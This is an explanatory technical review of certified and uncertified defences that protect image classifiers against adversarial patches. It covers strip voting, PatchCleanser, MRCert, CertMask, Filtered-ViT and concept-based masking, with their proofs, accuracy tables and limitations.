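A proof that a defence works has to cover every possible block. Levine and Feizi (2020) achieved this by limiting how much of the classifier's evidence a block can affect. In their method, as Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) summarise it in *Filtered-ViT*, the classifier sees one vertical strip of width s, with the rest of the picture removed, and predicts a class. It repeats this for every strip position, and the class predicted most often becomes the final answer. A picture w pixels wide has w strips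 if those that run off one side continue on the other.

Suppose a block m pixels wide starts at column b. A strip touches it only if the strip starts somewhere between column b − s + 1 and column b + m − 1, which gives

m + s − 1

strips. The other strips contain none of the block's pixels, so their votes cannot change. In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the correct class to its closest rival, and the lead shrinks by two for each vote. The answer is therefore certain to survive if the original lead is greater than 2(m + s − 1).

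With image width w = 224, strip width s = 19 and block width m = 32, the block touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. The correct class needs a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224. If all the other votes go to one rival, the correct class needs at least 163 votes. If no rival gets more than five, 106 are enough. The attacker's method and knowledge make no difference, because the proof assumes the attacker fully controls all 50 votes.

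| Block width (pixels) | Share of the area | Votes one block can change | Lead needed for one block | Lead needed for two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 34 | more than 68 | more than 136 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 50 | more than 100 | more than 200 |
| 48 | 4.6% | 66 | more than 132 | impossible |
| 64 | 8.2% | 82 | more than 164 | impossible |
| 94 | 17.6% | 112 | impossible | impossible |

A second block, far enough from the first, touches a separate set of strips and doubles the number of votes at risk. A picture with a lead of 120 votes is safe from any single 32-pixel block, but two such blocks could take 100 votes and reverse the result. Two 48-pixel blocks could change 132 votes, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in practice. Neither a recent voting method nor a recent masking method could certify any 224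 by 224 picture against two blocks of 48 pixels or more.

The certificate depends on the block's width, not its height. A full-height column 32 pixels wide touches no more vertical strips than a 32 by 32 square, although it covers seven times the area. A horizontal line one pixel high across the whole image touches all 224 strips, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

Narrower strips reduce the number of votes at risk but make each vote less reliable. A 19-pixel strip shows only 8.5% of the picture. Salman and colleagues (2022) used vision transformers, which cope well with missing parts of a picture, to cast the votes. According to Zhou and colleagues, this method certifies 38.3% of ImageNet pictures against a 32-pixel block and classifies 69.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding figures for Levine and Feizi's original method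 as 14.0% and 44.4%, at about the same block size.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser, published in 2022, hides small parts of the picture instead of nearly all of it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The defender first chooses a set of square masks so that at least one completely covers the block, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover a block p pixels wide.

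1. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, the defence returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the answer stays the same under all of these pairs, the defence returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the defence returns the majority answer.

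A picture is certified if, before any attack, the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own. If an attacker then adds a block, one of the masks hides it completely, which leaves the same image as the original under that mask. The classifier therefore labels the attacked picture correctly under that mask, and adding a second mask does not change the label.

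A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the block and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes step 2 with the first mask that hides the block, and the defence returns it. If the right answer is in the majority, every minority answer is wrong and fails, so the defence returns the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to recognise the picture with two large areas masked. Saxena and colleagues defended 32 by 32 pictures against 5 by 5 blocks, which cover 2.4% of the area, using 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels. Two masks can hide up to 16% of the picture, and the classifier must be correct for all 666 combinations. Using more masks allows each to be smaller, though never smaller than the block, but the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of masks.

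With normal training, this requirement limited PatchCleanser to certifying 1.7% of German traffic sign pictures for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. The error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge of the picture, but 50% to 59% with any of the four central masks, which hid the digits or symbol. Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on pictures hidden by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while the defended networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

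The defended ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 85.7% under an actual attack. The attack optimised its blocks against the undefended network, at a random position, and did not try to get past the masks. An attacker who knew the defence could lower accuracy further, but the proof guarantees at least 60.0% against any block of this size. Accuracy under the worst possible block is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7%.

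A second block also invalidates PatchCleanser's certificate, because a single mask may hide only one of the two. Zhou and colleagues explain that the defence would then need pairs of masks to detect an attack and four masks to recover the label. With their network, 38.7% of ImageNet images meet the four-mask condition for 16-pixel blocks and 15.6% for 32-pixel blocks.

The certificate also applies only to the unattacked picture, and an operator does not know whether a given picture already contains a block. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a block changes the classifier's answer on a certified picture, the altered picture always fails PatchCleanser's test. The defence still returns the right label, but the operator cannot tell from the test that the label is guaranteed.

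MRCert uses up to four masks, with different tests for pictures that appear clean and pictures that appear attacked. Zhou and colleagues ran a real attack on 500 ImageNet pictures. Of the pictures that the undefended network then misclassified, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% when the block was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32. The guarantee assumes that each incoming picture contains at most one block.

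### Certified accuracy by block size

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. This is the share of test pictures for which a method gives the right answer and proves that no single block of the stated size can change it. PatchGuard uses small receptive fields, so a block can affect only a few of the network's outputs. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. Greedy Cutout, by Saha and colleagues (2023), trains the classifier on partly hidden pictures to improve PatchCleanser.

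| Method | Unaltered pictures | 0.5% block | 1% block | 2% block | 3% block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's voting | 44.4% | – | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| *PatchGuard* | 54–55% | – | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Salman and colleagues' voting | 69.3% | – | – | 38.3% | – |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | – | 39.5% | – |
| PatchCURE | 81–82% | 63.5% | – | 53.4% | – |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 84% | – | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
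| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | – | – | 64.9% | – |

The figures come from Lyu and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues, who used different networks, so differences of a few points mean little. Masking methods are clearly more accurate than voting methods on unaltered pictures, because they show the classifier most of the picture. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for pictures with a single label, although Xiang and Mittal helped invent PatchCleanser.

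Certified accuracy depends heavily on the task. PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 96.4% of pictures against a 2% block on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and 89.1% against a 2.4% block on CIFAR-10. In Lyu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to nearly zero as the block grew from 30 to 130 pixels wide, at which point it covered about a third of the picture.

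Lyu and colleagues report much higher figures of 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for their own method, CertMask, against blocks of 1%, 2% and 3%. CertMask uses one round of masking, with a set of masks that covers every block position k times, usually with k = 6. If the answers for the masked pictures disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

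CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover every block position, but not that this rule recovers the right label. Suppose the classifier gives the right answer under six masks that hide the block and, by chance, under one more, but gives the same wrong answer under all the others. The right class then appears seven times, so the rule returns the majority label, which is wrong. An attacker might find this pattern hard to produce, but a certificate has to rule it out. The CertMask figures are therefore not comparable with the proven ones in the table.

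### Defences without a proof

Filtered-ViT, from November 2025, filters the picture to clean it before strip voting. It replaces each pixel with a weighted median of the colours around it, using windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels. Neighbours get more weight if they are close, similar in colour or in an area the network attends to. Khanal and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with one to four LaVAN patches in the corners. The table compares its accuracy under attack with that of Salman and colleagues' unfiltered voting.

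| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Voting without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| Two of 1% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Three of 1% | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The filter helped most against four small patches and hardly at all against one large patch with the same total area. Its window size may partly explain this. On a 224 by 224 picture, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide, so a 7-pixel window at its centre contains only patch pixels. The filter can blur the patch's fine detail there but has no clean colours to replace it with, and a larger patch has more of this interior. Placing the four patches in the corners also makes the test easier for strip voting, because they occupy only two sets of columns.

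These results are measured, even though Khanal and colleagues use the strip certificate's margin to define robust accuracy. The filter spreads a block's influence to nearby pixels, and the attention weights could spread it further, so the block may affect more than m + s − 1 strips. Khanal and colleagues offer no proof that accounts for this and report no attack designed to get past the filter. Their accuracy figures for unaltered pictures are also puzzling, because they range from 85.1% to 67.5% depending on the number and size of the patches, although an unaltered picture contains none.

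*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, October 2025) describes a defence that looks for the block through its effect on the network. It breaks the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, called concepts, and ranks them by their influence on the answer. For each of the two most influential concepts, it then blurs the 5% of pixels where that concept is strongest. Unlike PatchCleanser, it does not require the defender to know the block's size. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps were poor at locating blocks in earlier tests, but this defence can tolerate some imprecision because it may blur up to a tenth of the picture.

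On ImageNette, a ResNet-50 defended by concept-based masking recovered the correct label for 94.4%, 96.0% and 95.9% of successfully attacked images, with blocks covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. PatchCleanser recovered 92.2%, 91.2% and 90.3% in the same test, but Mehrotra and colleagues had reduced its mask setting from 6 to 3. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the full version of PatchCleanser with a similar ResNet had certified accuracies of 96.4%, 94.4% and 93.5%. Mehrotra and colleagues' comparison therefore does not show that concept-based masking is better than the full version of PatchCleanser.

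Mehrotra and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. They acknowledge that such an attacker might design a block that changes which concepts look important, so that the defence blurs the wrong pixels.
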